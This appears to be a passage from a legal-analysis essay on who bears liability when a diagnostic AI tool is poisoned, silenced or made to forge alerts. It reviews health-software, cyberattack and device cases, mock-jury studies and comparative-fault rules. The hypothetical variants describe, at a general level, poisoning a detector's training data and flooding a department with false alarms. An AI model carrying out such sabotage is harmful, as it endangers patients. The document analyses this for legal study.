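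The nearest precedent for variant D is the case of Practice Fusion, an electronic health records company. Its software displayed alerts that suggested treatments to doctors while they were seeing patients. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the company admitted that it had asked an opioid manufacturer for nearly $1 million in return for creating an alert about pain. Both companies expected the alert to make doctors prescribe more extended-release opioids. The manufacturer's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it.

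The government also alleged that Practice Fusion had made thirteen similar arrangements with drug companies. The companies allegedly helped choose the medical guidelines behind an alert, set the criteria for when it would appear and sometimes wrote its text. The alerts followed criteria that people had written, so nobody had to corrupt a trained model. But to the doctor, an alert looked like neutral medical advice, as the skewed detector's output would in variant D.

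Covington's *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020) notes that the settlement identified the manufacturer only as "Pharma Co. X". Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, admitted making the payments when it pleaded guilty to federal crimes later that year.

Practice Fusion paid the $145 million as follows:

| Payment | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
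| Criminal fine | $25.4 million | Federal government |
| Forfeited proceeds | Nearly $1 million | Federal government |
| Civil settlement, federal share | About $113.4 million | Federal government |
| Civil settlement, state share | Up to $5.2 million | States that joined |

The states' share of Practice Fusion's civil settlement was less than 5%, although the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces $118 Million Agreement with Practice Fusion* (2020) gives the impression that they negotiated all of it. The settlement resolved claims about skewed alerts and also claims that Practice Fusion had obtained a government certification by lying about whether its software could export patient records. The civil claims remained allegations, except for the conduct that the company admitted in the criminal case.

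The Justice Department treated the prescribers as misled by the company and announced no action against them, but their patients could still sue. The department said that the alerts did not always reflect accepted medical standards, and under the scheme that Price and colleagues set out, a doctor who departs from usual care on bad advice is liable. Doctors are trained to decide whether to prescribe an opioid without an alert, which weakens the defense that nobody would have suspected an alert in certified software.

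None of the $145 million was set aside for patients. A patient who became addicted would have to prove that the alert appeared during their appointment, that it changed the prescription, and that a different prescription would have avoided the addiction. The government said only that doctors wrote numerous prescriptions after receiving sponsored alerts, which doesn't show how many the alerts caused. Purdue's bankruptcy plan provides hundreds of millions of dollars for people harmed by its opioids, but those claims don't depend on whether a doctor saw the alert.

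The case might still help a patient in variant D. Practice Fusion's agreement with prosecutors required it to publish documents about its conduct on a website and let an independent body review any future sponsored alert. Similar documents could give a nodule patient evidence of payment, which is otherwise hard to find.

The criminal charges are harder to apply to variant D. The federal Anti-Kickback Statute forbids payments meant to generate business that federal health programmes pay for. That covers an opioid maker paying to increase prescriptions, but in variant D the paying company wants fewer findings. If it were an insurer trying to avoid the cost of follow-up scans, it would be paying to reduce business, and prosecutors would probably have to rely on general fraud laws.

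### A heart-screening report that said "normal"

In *Sampson v. HeartWise*, a patient died after software gave reassuring results, though nobody alleged any tampering. Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went to an Alabama clinic in August 2015. His father had died of an inherited heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had it too. The clinic ran a set of up to 31 tests under licence from HeartWise. Clinic staff took the measurements and sent them to HeartWise, whose employees entered them into software that marked each result as normal or abnormal.

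Sampson's heart ultrasound measurements came back normal. One of the clinic's doctors later testified that nobody had interpreted the actual images before Sampson died. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner in effect told him he was healthy. He collapsed and died less than three weeks later, and an autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle.

Sampson's widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors, and the trial judge ruled against her on everything. The Alabama Supreme Court's 2023 opinion, available as Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, reversed part of that ruling:

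| Claim | Result on appeal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, clinic and doctors | Revived | They had never asked the judge to rule on this claim |
| Negligence, HeartWise | Failed | Interpreting the tests was the doctors' job, and no expert faulted the software |
| Fraud, HeartWise | Revived | Its website may have helped persuade Sampson to go |
| Fraud, clinic | Failed | He had already arrived when he saw its posters and brochures |

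Stanford HAI treats the case as support for the view that physicians must check software output. The opinion supports this view only weakly, because the court revived the negligence claim against the doctors for a purely procedural reason and did not decide whether they should have looked at the ultrasound images.

The ruling on HeartWise's negligence is more informative. The court said HeartWise would have been responsible for two kinds of mistake, entering the data wrongly and using inaccurate criteria in the software. Sampson's widow had alleged neither and had no evidence of either. Her own cardiology expert said the program was meant for people in their fifties and that the clinic should never have put a 29-year-old through it.

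A patient harmed by a poisoned detector could easily make the same mistake. Unaware of the poisoning, the patient would naturally complain that the tool and the radiologist had misread the scan, and the manufacturer could answer, as HeartWise did, that reading scans is the doctor's responsibility. If the patient learned of the poisoning in time, the claim would become one about corrupted software, which the Alabama court treated as the developer's responsibility.

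The fraud claim depended on HeartWise's advertising, which included a brochure promising to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". The court let the claim continue because the family had probably read the company's website together before booking, although Sampson had written on a form that he heard about the clinic from his sister. The court did not decide whether HeartWise's statements were false or whether they caused the death, because HeartWise had not properly challenged either point. A nodule patient would rarely have such a claim, because patients don't choose a hospital after reading about its nodule detector.

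### Stolen data at UPMC

*Dittman v. UPMC* (2018) concerned a hacker who broke into the personnel database of the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center and stole the names, Social Security numbers and bank details of about 62,000 current and former employees. Criminals used some of this information to claim false tax refunds. The employees alleged that UPMC had not encrypted the data properly or set up adequate firewalls and login checks.

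Two lower courts dismissed the case, partly because they did not want to impose a new duty on an organisation that was itself the victim of a crime. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court disagreed, holding that UPMC owed its employees reasonable care because it had created the risk of theft by requiring them to hand over the information and then storing it on a computer connected to the internet. If its security was as poor as the employees alleged, the hacker's crime was within that risk and did not relieve UPMC of its duty. The court also held that the employees could sue for purely financial losses, because the duty did not come from a contract.

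This reasoning would help the patient in variant A. A hospital that keeps scans on a networked archive also creates a risk that someone will break in, and a Pennsylvania hospital could not easily argue that the intruder's crime removed its duty. It would probably argue that *Dittman* is about keeping data secret, whereas the patient's complaint is that someone changed it. That distinction seems unconvincing, since weak passwords and poor access controls expose data to both theft and alteration.

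The court was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so it had to assume that the allegations were true. Courts in some other states have refused to recognise a similar duty. UPMC later settled for $2.65 million, so no jury decided whether its security had been careless.

*Dittman* is also unusual because the authorities caught the hacker, a former government IT specialist, who was sentenced to seven years in prison in 2021. Even so, it was UPMC that paid the employees' settlement. The employees had less trouble with proof than the nodule patient would. An employee who finds that a stranger has filed a tax return in their name knows that a crime has occurred, but a patient can't tell from a growing tumour whether someone interfered with the scan.

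### A birth during a ransomware attack

The best-known US lawsuit over a death after a hospital cyberattack is Teiranni Kidd's suit against Springhill Medical Center in Mobile, Alabama. A copy of a court filing on ccinfo.nl dates the attack to 9 July 2019. Kidd arrived to give birth a week later, while the hospital was still working on paper. Her daughter, Nicko Silar, was born on 17 July with severe brain damage and the umbilical cord around her neck, and died nine months later.

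Screens at the nurses' station would normally have shown the baby's heart rate. According to the lawsuit, the only record of it during the attack was a paper printout at the bedside, so fewer people could see that the baby was in distress. The suit also alleged that the hospital concealed the attack's effects on care, and that Kidd would have gone elsewhere if she had known.

The defendants blamed each other. AP's *Suit blames baby's death on cyberattack at Alabama hospital* reports that the hospital said any fault was the doctor's because she knew about the attack, while the doctor denied doing anything that hurt the baby. Springhill's chief executive, quoted by Advisory Board (2021), said the hospital and its independent physicians had concluded it was safe to stay open.

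Kidd had unusually good evidence of causation. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the obstetrician had texted a nurse manager that she would have performed a caesarean section if she had seen the monitor readout. The hospital could still have argued that the printout was available and that the staff should have read it.

*Hospital Allegedly Skirting Ransomware Death Suit Settlement* (McGee, DataBreachToday, 2024) reported that the parties settled on 15 April 2024, two weeks before the trial was due to start. A month later, Kidd's lawyers asked the court to enforce the agreement, claiming that the hospital was refusing to pay unless she accepted new terms. The settlement amount and the disputed terms are redacted. Claims Journal (2025) reported only that the hospital settled.

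McGee also quotes two lawyers who had no part in the case. Rachel Rose thought other families might not have sued over similar deaths because causation is so hard to prove. Steven Teppler predicted that claims about security failures would be easier to litigate than ordinary malpractice. Both could be right, because a hospital's emails and security assessments may show plainly that it neglected its systems, but not what would have happened to a particular patient if it hadn't.

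The settlement shows that a hospital may pay to end such a case, but it doesn't establish that the hospital was liable or set a precedent on the attacker's role. The clinician's position also differs from the nodule case, where a radiologist using a manipulated tool doesn't know that anything is missing. Springhill's staff knew that their systems were down, so the hospital could argue that the doctor should have compensated for the missing information.

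### Deaths in Düsseldorf and London

In September 2020 ransomware disabled much of Düsseldorf University Hospital. An ambulance carrying a 78-year-old woman with an aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery, had to take her to Wuppertal instead. CCDCOE's *German hospital ransomware attack (2020)*, an account by NATO's cyber defence centre, puts the extra journey at 32 kilometres and says she died shortly after arriving. German prosecutors opened a negligent homicide investigation into the hackers, and newspapers around the world reported her death as the first from a cyberattack.

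Two months later, Cologne's chief public prosecutor, Markus Hartmann, concluded that the attack had not caused the woman's death. Pressman (2020), in *Fact check*, quotes his finding that the delay "was of no relevance to the final outcome". She was so ill that she would have died anyway.

A lower standard of proof in a civil court would not have changed this. In Simons's terms, the delay added almost nothing to the patient's risk of death, so her family would have recovered almost nothing even in a state that compensates for a lost chance. A missed lung nodule is different because fourteen months of growth can add a good deal to the risk.

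On 3 June 2024, ransomware hit Synnovis, which runs blood tests for hospitals in south-east London. Two of the hospital trusts it serves part-own it, according to NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident*. Hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and 1,700 planned procedures. In June 2025 one of the owners, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust, confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack and that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed.

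This is a more credible finding than the early reports from Düsseldorf. The trust had reviewed the patient's care in detail, and as a part-owner of Synnovis it had no obvious reason to exaggerate. But the wait was one of several contributing factors, and the trust did not publish the others. NHS safety investigations are meant to help hospitals learn from incidents and don't decide who is liable. In court, the family would still have to prove that someone was negligent and that this made enough difference to the outcome. Negligence may be easier to prove, since Digital Health News' *Patient death linked to cyber attack on NHS pathology provider* (2025) notes that two-factor authentication could have prevented the attack.

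The official count of injuries also changed. In November 2024, the local NHS body reported five cases of moderate harm, 114 of low harm and none that were serious. By January, data that Bloomberg News obtained included two cases of severe harm and 11 of moderate harm. The trust did not publicly confirm the death until a year after the attack. A hospital could easily overlook an attack that changed a few scans, given how long it took to count the injuries from one that shut down laboratories across part of London.

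### Insecure devices with no known victim

In August 2016 the investment firm Muddy Waters published a report on security flaws in St. Jude Medical's heart devices, after betting that the company's share price would fall. The FDA later confirmed some of the flaws, and in August 2017 it announced a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. Without the update, someone nearby with commercially available equipment could have drained a pacemaker's battery or changed how it paced the heart. The FDA knew of no patients harmed in this way.

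Patients went to a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes. Based on the company's experience with earlier updates, about 0.003% of devices, or roughly 14 of the 465,000, might stop working completely. Doctors therefore had to weigh a small known risk against an attack that had never happened outside a test. A hospital with a patch for a nodule detector has an easier choice, because it can try the patch on a spare computer first.

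In January 2025, the FDA warned about Contec patient monitors, which display vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure. Federal analysts found that the monitors' software sent patient data to an internet address written into its code, and could download and run files from that address without checking them. The FDA advised hospitals to disconnect the monitors from their networks, and to stop using any that depended on remote monitoring. It was not aware of any related injuries or deaths.

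The analysts called this a deliberately hidden means of access. Claroty, a security company, thought careless design was more likely, since the manufacturer's manual told hospitals to use the same address when setting up their networks. The disagreement matters to a prosecutor trying to prove intent, but much less to an injured patient with a product liability claim, because a monitor that runs files from a stranger's computer is unsafe whether or not anyone meant it to be.

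A dispute over Illumina's gene sequencers led to a payment, whereas the pacemaker update and the Contec warning led to no compensation. Laboratories use some of the sequencers to diagnose genetic disease. In April 2023 the FDA warned that a flaw in their software could let an intruder change settings remotely and produce altered results or none at all. This is the closest of the device cases to a manipulated diagnosis, although the FDA had no reports that anyone had exploited the flaw.

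Erica Lenore, a former Illumina manager, sued the company on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act. This law lets the government recover up to three times its loss from anyone who knowingly causes it to pay a false claim, and gives the whistleblower a share. The government alleged that Illumina had sold sequencers to federal agencies between 2016 and 2023 without an adequate security programme, while falsely stating that the software met recognised security standards. In July 2025 Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million without admitting liability, and Lenore received $1.9 million of it.

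The government maintained that the claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into a sequencer. It complained that it had paid for secure machines and received insecure ones. The car owners in *Cahen* and *Flynn* made much the same complaint and lost because they couldn't prove that they had overpaid. Illumina settled before a court could rule on the government's argument, so the difference in outcomes may be due as much to the defendants' willingness to go to trial as to the law.

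### Who has obtained money

These cases suggest that regulators and whistleblowers have obtained money where injured patients struggled to prove causation. The pattern holds in some of them but not all:

| Case | Who received money | Was proof of a patient's injury needed? | Fits the pattern? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice Fusion | Federal government and states | No | Yes |
| Illumina | Federal government and a whistleblower | No | Yes |
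| *Sampson* | Nobody in the 2023 ruling | Yes | Partly, since some claims survived |
| Springhill | The mother, under a disputed settlement | Yes, but the case ended before trial | No |
| *Dittman* | Employees | No, only financial loss | No |
| Düsseldorf | Nobody | Yes, in a criminal case | Partly, since prosecutors failed |
| St. Jude and Contec | Nobody | No | No, since the FDA obtained fixes and warnings but no money |

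The type of claim explains these results better than who brought it. Public prosecutors in Düsseldorf had far greater powers than a patient but could not prove that the attack caused the death. In *Dittman*, private individuals won a settlement without any regulator's help because their loss was financial and easy to trace. Practice Fusion and Illumina paid the government large sums over false statements and improper payments, claims that required no evidence about a particular patient.

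In the UK, the data protection regulator also seems able to fine a company for protecting personal data badly without showing that anyone became ill. In March 2025 it fined Advanced, a software supplier to the NHS, £3.07 million for security failings that led to a ransomware attack.

Only the Illumina case has a publicly credited whistleblower, so whistleblowers have played a smaller part in these cases than the pattern implies. Publicity also skews the comparison, because the Justice Department announces its settlements while hospitals and their insurers usually insist on confidentiality. Injured patients may have been paid in other cases that never became public. Even without that skew, eight or nine cases are too few to support a firm conclusion.

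A government case could still be the nodule patient's best source of evidence, particularly in variant D, where an employee may know about the payments. But whistleblower suits under the False Claims Act begin under seal and often stay sealed for a year or more while the government investigates. The patient could remain unaware of the scheme while the time limit for a malpractice claim against the radiologist runs out.

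## Mock-jury experiments on who is blamed

Courts have decided very few cases about AI-assisted diagnosis, so researchers invent malpractice cases and ask members of the public to judge them. Each participant reads one version of a case, chosen at random. If two versions differ only in what the AI reported, that detail probably explains any clear difference between the two groups' answers.

### Following or overruling a recommended dose

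Under Price and colleagues' account of the law, physicians are liable only if they depart from usual care, but jurors might not reason that way. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this on US adults in March 2020 in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). In their scenario, a hospital's AI tool recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. The dose is either standard (900 mg every three weeks) or non-standard (4,500 mg), and the physician either accepts or rejects it. The treatment harms her in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so higher scores mean less blame.

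In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with Americans, Germans, and physicians at four German university hospitals. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts and have no malpractice juries. The table gives the average ratings.

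| AI recommends | Physician | US adults, 2020 (1,356) | US adults, 2023 (1,202) | German adults, 2023 (1,358) | German physicians, 2023–24 (248) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepts | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejects | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose | Accepts | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose | Rejects | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

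(The journal prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

All four groups gave their lowest rating to the physician who rejected standard advice, as the legal scheme would predict. The ratings did not support the scheme's other prediction, that accepting non-standard advice is riskier than rejecting it. American participants in 2020 thought it slightly more reasonable to accept the unusual dose, and the later samples showed no clear difference. Tobia and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked whether most physicians would have made the same choice, so it may also hold in states that judge physicians by custom.

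Participants may have been deferring to the AI, or they may simply have disliked seeing a physician reject correct advice. Every version ended in harm, so the advice was always wrong when the physician accepted it and right when the physician rejected it.

Among Americans, the gap between accepting and rejecting the standard dose also shrank, from 1.90 points to 0.71. Tacconelli and colleagues present their result as a replication, which is fair for the direction of the effect but not its size. Changing attitudes might explain the drop, but so might differences in who was excluded. The 2020 analysis excluded about a third of the people who finished, mostly for failing comprehension checks, and the later one excluded nearly half of its American participants.

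### Missed findings on a scan

Jurors may well expect a radiologist to see a tumour, though they can't expect a physician to see that a dose is wrong. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested radiology cases of this kind in a study published in *NEJM AI* on 22 May 2025. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, they recruited two groups of 652 and 682 people. The study used two stories, one about a missed brain bleed and the other about a missed lung cancer. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) adds that the participants were US adults whose primary language was English, and that they answered a single yes-or-no question, whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. A "no" counted as siding with the patient.

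Some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong. The researchers set the false omission rate, the share of "nothing found" results that are wrong, at 1% and the false discovery rate, the share of alerts that are wrong, at 50%.

| What participants read | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also found nothing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
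| AI also found nothing, 1% of such results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged the abnormality, 50% of its alerts are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Mock jurors blamed radiologists more for missing an abnormality when an AI had caught it than when no AI was used. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) calls this an "AI penalty". When the AI also missed the abnormality, blame did not clearly differ from the no-AI condition, but with only about 130 people in each condition, the experiment could have failed to detect a modest difference.

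In an older experiment, *Physician evaluation following medical errors* (2006), medical students and undergraduates blamed physicians less for an error if the physicians had agreed with a computerised decision aid. They blamed physicians who defied the aid about as much as those who had used no aid. Both studies suggest that a physician fares worse after overruling a tool than after agreeing with it, but they differ on whether the physician would have fared better without one.

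Disclosing the error rates had a large effect in the brain-bleed case. In the lung-cancer case the drops were 7.1 and 5.6 percentage points, small enough to be due to chance in groups of this size. A lawyer defending a missed-nodule case should therefore expect disclosure to help less than the headline results suggest. The researchers thought the results might differ because participants viewed the severity of the outcomes and the conditions differently in the two cases.

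Bernstein explains the effect by saying that people think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect", and become more sympathetic to the radiologist once they know it makes mistakes. This explanation fits the 50% figure well but seems less convincing for the 1% figure, which describes a very reliable tool. In that case, participants may instead have reasoned that if such a good tool missed the bleed, it must have been hard to see.

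### Reading the scan twice

A second study by Bernstein's team, published in *Nature Health* on 10 March 2026, again used a missed brain bleed but varied the radiologist's workflow. In both versions, the AI flagged the bleed and the radiologist reported a normal scan. In one, the radiologist read the images once, with the AI's result already available. In the other, the radiologist read them before seeing the result and again afterwards. According to AJMC (2026), a managed care journal, 106 of the 142 participants (74.7%) who read about a single reading sided with the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 (52.9%) who read about a double reading.

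The 52.9% is close to the 56.3% in the earlier study for a radiologist who used no AI. If the two samples are comparable, reading twice removed most or all of the extra blame associated with AI, even though the radiologist made the same mistake.

The study did not examine why. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward a deliberate process and see a single reading as deference to the machine. The point about deference is odd, because the radiologist had overruled the machine. Perhaps participants thought that a radiologist who looked twice had tried harder.

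### Why physicians attract the blame

Participants in these experiments judged only the physician, so the results can't show whether jurors would rather blame the hospital or the manufacturer. A 2025 Viewpoint in *JAMA Health Forum* by Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins and two co-authors addresses that question, but its argument rests on other people's research. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) summarises the Viewpoint's claim that people consistently see physicians as more liable than AI vendors, healthcare organisations or regulators.

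The article's explanation is that people think the human operator controls how the technology is used, so responsibility "unduly shifts" to that person (quoted in Bettelheim 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*). Myers and his co-authors want hospitals to take on more of the burden, for example by giving physicians checklists for evaluating AI output and by tracking which uses of AI work well.

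The argument is plausible, and covert manipulation makes the perception less accurate. A radiologist can still choose whether to accept a poisoned tool's output, but someone else has determined that output. It is an open question whether jurors who knew this would blame the radiologist less.

### Mock verdicts and real trials

Participants in the recent experiments answered online, alone, after reading a short description of a case. They heard no witnesses and had at most a few written lines on the law in place of a judge's instructions. In a real malpractice trial, experts for each side would argue about whether a competent radiologist would have seen the abnormality, and the jurors would then have to agree on a verdict. The 63.5% of individual participants who sided with the patient is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often patients would win at trial.

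The percentages probably overstate how often real juries would find against the radiologist. More than half of the participants did so even when no AI was involved, whereas physicians win most of the close cases that reach real juries, according to Peters. The differences between conditions are more informative, although deliberation could enlarge or reduce those too.

In a more realistic experiment, *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?*, Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2006) filmed eight versions of a malpractice trial about possible appendicitis and sent them on DVD to 1,000 adults eligible for jury service. In some versions, the physician had used a scoring system to help with the diagnosis. The experiment still left out deliberation, because people watched the DVD at home.

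Most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury, but mock-jury experiments still matter to them because both sides bargain with a likely verdict in mind. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the *Nature Health* study, told Radiology Business in *Medical malpractice and AI* that such information is vital when deciding whether to settle.

### A silenced tool and a forged alert

If nobody discovers the manipulation in variant B, the trial would look like the version in which the AI also found nothing. The lung-cancer result suggests that the AI's negative result would neither help nor hurt the radiologist much. In variant A, jurors might react the same way if they knew only that both the AI and the radiologist had missed a cancer, even though nobody could have seen the nodule.

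The 1% error rate is misleading if someone has poisoned the tool. The manufacturer would have measured that rate on ordinary scans, and the poisoned tool may miss nodules like this one almost every time. A radiologist's lawyer who quoted the rate would invite jurors to conclude that the nodule was hard to see, when the tool missed it only because of the sabotage. The patient's lawyer should object, but can't without knowing about the poisoning.

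Discovering the attack could help either the radiologist or the patient. Jurors might feel sorry for a radiologist whom a criminal had deceived. They might also decide that the tool's failure to mark the nodule no longer excuses anyone, since the nodule was plainly on the scan. If the patient's expert showed that a clean version of the model marks the nodule, that could hurt the radiologist much as a real alert would, even though the tool never displayed one.

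It is also unclear whether reading the scan twice would help here. According to AJMC, the *Nature Health* result may not apply when the AI misses the abnormality. A record that the radiologist found nothing before opening the AI result would show care, but it would make it hard to argue that the tool caused the mistake.

A forged alert creates the opposite problem. Suppose an intruder makes the tool flag a harmless spot on a healthy scan, and the radiologist correctly dismisses it. A year later the patient has lung cancer that began after the scan. The stored alert looks like an accurate warning, and a jury that didn't know about the intruder would be in much the same position as the group in which 78.7% sided with the patient. The image is intact, so the defence could ask experts to examine the flagged spot, but it would have to persuade jurors that an alert that seems to have been right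 was wrong. The alert could also raise the price of a settlement in a case that never reaches a jury.

Proof that an alert was forged should help the radiologist more than evidence of a general error rate, because a forged alert gives no information about the patient. Even with a 50% error rate, each alert is still as likely to be right as wrong. It is not known whether jurors would fully disregard a forged alert.

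Radiologists who fear the AI penalty may also stop dismissing alerts. Bettelheim reports that Bernstein worries about defensive medicine, where radiologists order extra scans and tests to protect themselves. An attacker could exploit this by flooding a department with false alarms, which would cost money and frighten patients even if nobody sued.

### An experiment with a disclosed attack

None of these experiments told participants that someone had hacked the AI, and no other published mock-jury study appears to have done so. A useful test could start with the lung-cancer story and assign each participant to one of six versions:

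- The tool finds nothing, and the story gives no reason.
- The tool finds nothing because of an ordinary software error.
- The tool finds nothing because someone poisoned its training data, but the nodule is visible on the scan.
- Someone has erased the nodule from the scan, so neither the tool nor the radiologist could find it.
- The tool flags a spot that the radiologist dismisses, and the story gives no reason to doubt the alert.
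- The tool flags the same spot, and investigators have proved that an intruder forged the alert.

A researcher needs the version with an ordinary error to tell whether participants are reacting to the crime or just to the news that the software was faulty. Participants who had read nothing about an attack could learn of it after giving a verdict and then answer again, which would show whether a first impression of carelessness persists.

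Participants should also divide the fault among the radiologist, the hospital, the manufacturer and the attacker, because a yes-or-no question about the radiologist can't show whom else they blame. Reliably detecting a change of ten percentage points would require about 380 people per version, nearly three times as many as in the *NEJM AI* study. The total would be roughly 2,300, about the number of Americans Tacconelli and colleagues recruited.

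## Dividing the loss when the attacker is not found

In most US states, a jury that finds several parties at fault must assign each a percentage of the blame, a system called comparative fault. It began as a way to reduce an award when the injured person was partly to blame, but the nodule patient did nothing wrong, so here it only divides the loss among the others, including the attacker. The attacker will probably never pay anything, and state laws differ on who should cover that share.

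### One loss and four shares

Suppose the patient in variant C has lost $2,000,000. The manufacturer was slow to fix a known flaw, the hospital left the tool exposed in the meantime, an unknown attacker used the flaw to suppress the tool's findings, and the radiologist skimmed a readable scan. The jury assigns 50% of the fault to the attacker, 25% to the manufacturer, 15% to the hospital and 10% to the radiologist. These shares are invented, and another jury could choose quite different ones on the same evidence.

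Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, while joint and several liability lets the patient collect the full amount from any one defendant. Section 14 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability* is a compromise under which a party that is liable because it failed to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional tort owes the attacker's share as well as its own.

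| Rule | Manufacturer owes | Hospital owes | Radiologist owes | Most the patient can collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $500,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Section 14 binds manufacturer and hospital | Up to $1,500,000 | Up to $1,300,000 | $200,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Joint and several liability | Up to $2,000,000 | Up to $2,000,000 | Up to $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| European product claim against the manufacturer alone | Up to $2,000,000 | Not sued | Not sued | $2,000,000 |

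The patient can't collect the attacker's $1,000,000 twice. Under section 14, the manufacturer and the hospital would probably split it in proportion to their own shares, so the manufacturer would pay $1,125,000 in total and the hospital $675,000. The radiologist still owes only $200,000, because a radiologist's duty to read the scan doesn't include keeping intruders out of the software.

Under the European claim, the patient can recover the full amount more simply, because the attacker's part in the harm doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes. So the manufacturer, rather than the patient, bears the risk that nobody finds the attacker.

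Section 14 doesn't extend to a manufacturer whose only lapse was poor testing, because that is not a failure to guard against an attack. The attacker must also have committed an intentional tort, which generally means intending the harm or knowing that it was practically certain. An intruder who erases a nodule from a patient's scan would qualify. A vandal who changed server settings without knowing what the server did might not, and neither might an AI agent that nobody had told to attack. The patient could then have to bear $1,000,000 of the loss, even though the hospital's security was just as poor as in the nodule case.

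### A share for someone nobody can name

A state also has to decide whether a jury may assign fault to an unidentified person who is not in court. Texas law lets a defendant designate an unknown criminal as a responsible third party under the name John Doe or Jane Doe. *The End Game of Tort Reform* (Bublick, 2003) cites an Arizona case in which the court compared a bar's negligence with the fault of an unidentified attacker.

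If a state doesn't allow this, the three remaining parties bear the whole loss. In the same proportions as before, the manufacturer's share becomes 50%, the hospital's 30% and the radiologist's 20%. The patient can collect all $2,000,000 even under several liability, but the radiologist owes $400,000, twice as much as before. Section 14 is better for the radiologist because it assigns the attacker's share to the parties whose job was to stop the attack.

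If nobody discovers the attack, a jury that thinks the tool simply failed will divide the whole loss among the manufacturer, the hospital and the radiologist. In a state with several liability, proof that a criminal was involved could therefore halve what the patient collects. The patient may need that proof anyway to show what was wrong with the tool, but the hospital and the manufacturer have a financial reason to look for it, a reason they don't have in a state that follows section 14.

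### Comparing intent with carelessness

Some courts refuse to compare a criminal's fault with a careless party's. Bublick found in 2003 that most courts that had considered the question refused, and that an emerging minority allowed the comparison.

Her main example is the Nebraska case *Brandon v. County of Richardson*. Teena Brandon reported a rape to the county sheriff's department, which made no effort to arrest the two rapists or protect Brandon, and within a week they murdered Brandon. Brandon's mother sued the county. The trial judge found the county negligent but assigned 85% of the $80,000 in non-economic damages to the murderers. He also reduced the award by 1% for Brandon's own supposed negligence. Including its share of the $6,223 in economic damages, the county owed $17,361, about a fifth of the total. The Nebraska Supreme Court reversed both the split with the murderers and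 the 1% reduction. If a jury assigned 85% to the attacker in the nodule case, the patient would collect only $300,000 under several liability.

Bublick argues that such comparisons can "effectively repeal the very defendant duties that states intend to create". Her point is persuasive for security failures because a jury is likely to assign a larger share of responsibility to a more wicked attacker. A hospital would therefore pay least for failing to stop the worst attacks.

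The opposing argument is that a party who is 15% to blame should not pay for most of the loss. Indiana's courts took both sides in a case about a guest killed at a motel. The Court of Appeals adopted section 14 (excerpted in Indiana Office of Court Services, 2012), but the state's Supreme Court declined to. The Supreme Court relied on a statute that defines fault to include intentional acts and requires juries to consider people who are not parties (*Santelli v. Rahmatullah*, Indiana Office of Court Services, 2013). The statute also stops defendants from recovering contributions from each other, and the court thought it incongruous to make the motel owner pay the killer's share with no right to claim it back.

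The opinion cites Alaska, Idaho and North Dakota as states with similar rules, and Kansas, Florida and Tennessee as states that refuse to let a careless party reduce its liability this way. But a later Florida law, passed in 2023, requires juries to consider the criminal's fault when someone injured on commercial property sues the owner over poor security. It is unclear whether that law covers a hospital's computer network.

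The court noted that Indiana's comparative fault statute exempts malpractice suits, so joint and several liability appears to survive in them. In the nodule case, a careless radiologist might therefore owe the entire loss, up to Indiana's cap on malpractice damages, while the manufacturer that left the flaw unfixed would owe 25%, which is almost the reverse of section 14.

California divides damages by type. Under Proposition 51, each defendant owes only its share of non-economic damages, such as pain, but is jointly and severally liable for economic damages, such as medical bills (Lewis Brisbois, *Applications of Joint & Several Liability in CA Personal Injury Lawsuits*, 2014). If $1,200,000 of the patient's loss were economic, the patient could collect all of that and half of the remaining $800,000, or $1,600,000, before any malpractice cap. A defendant that commits an intentional tort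 loses some of this protection, so the manufacturer in variant D, which skewed its own tool for money, would have trouble using the radiologist's carelessness to reduce what it owes.

### The shares when someone altered the scan

In variant A, the attacker erased the nodule from the image, so the radiologist was not at fault and the radiologist's 10% share is removed. If the other parties' shares stay in the same proportion to each other, the attacker bears 55.6%, the manufacturer 27.8% and the hospital 16.7%. Under several liability, the patient would collect about $889,000.

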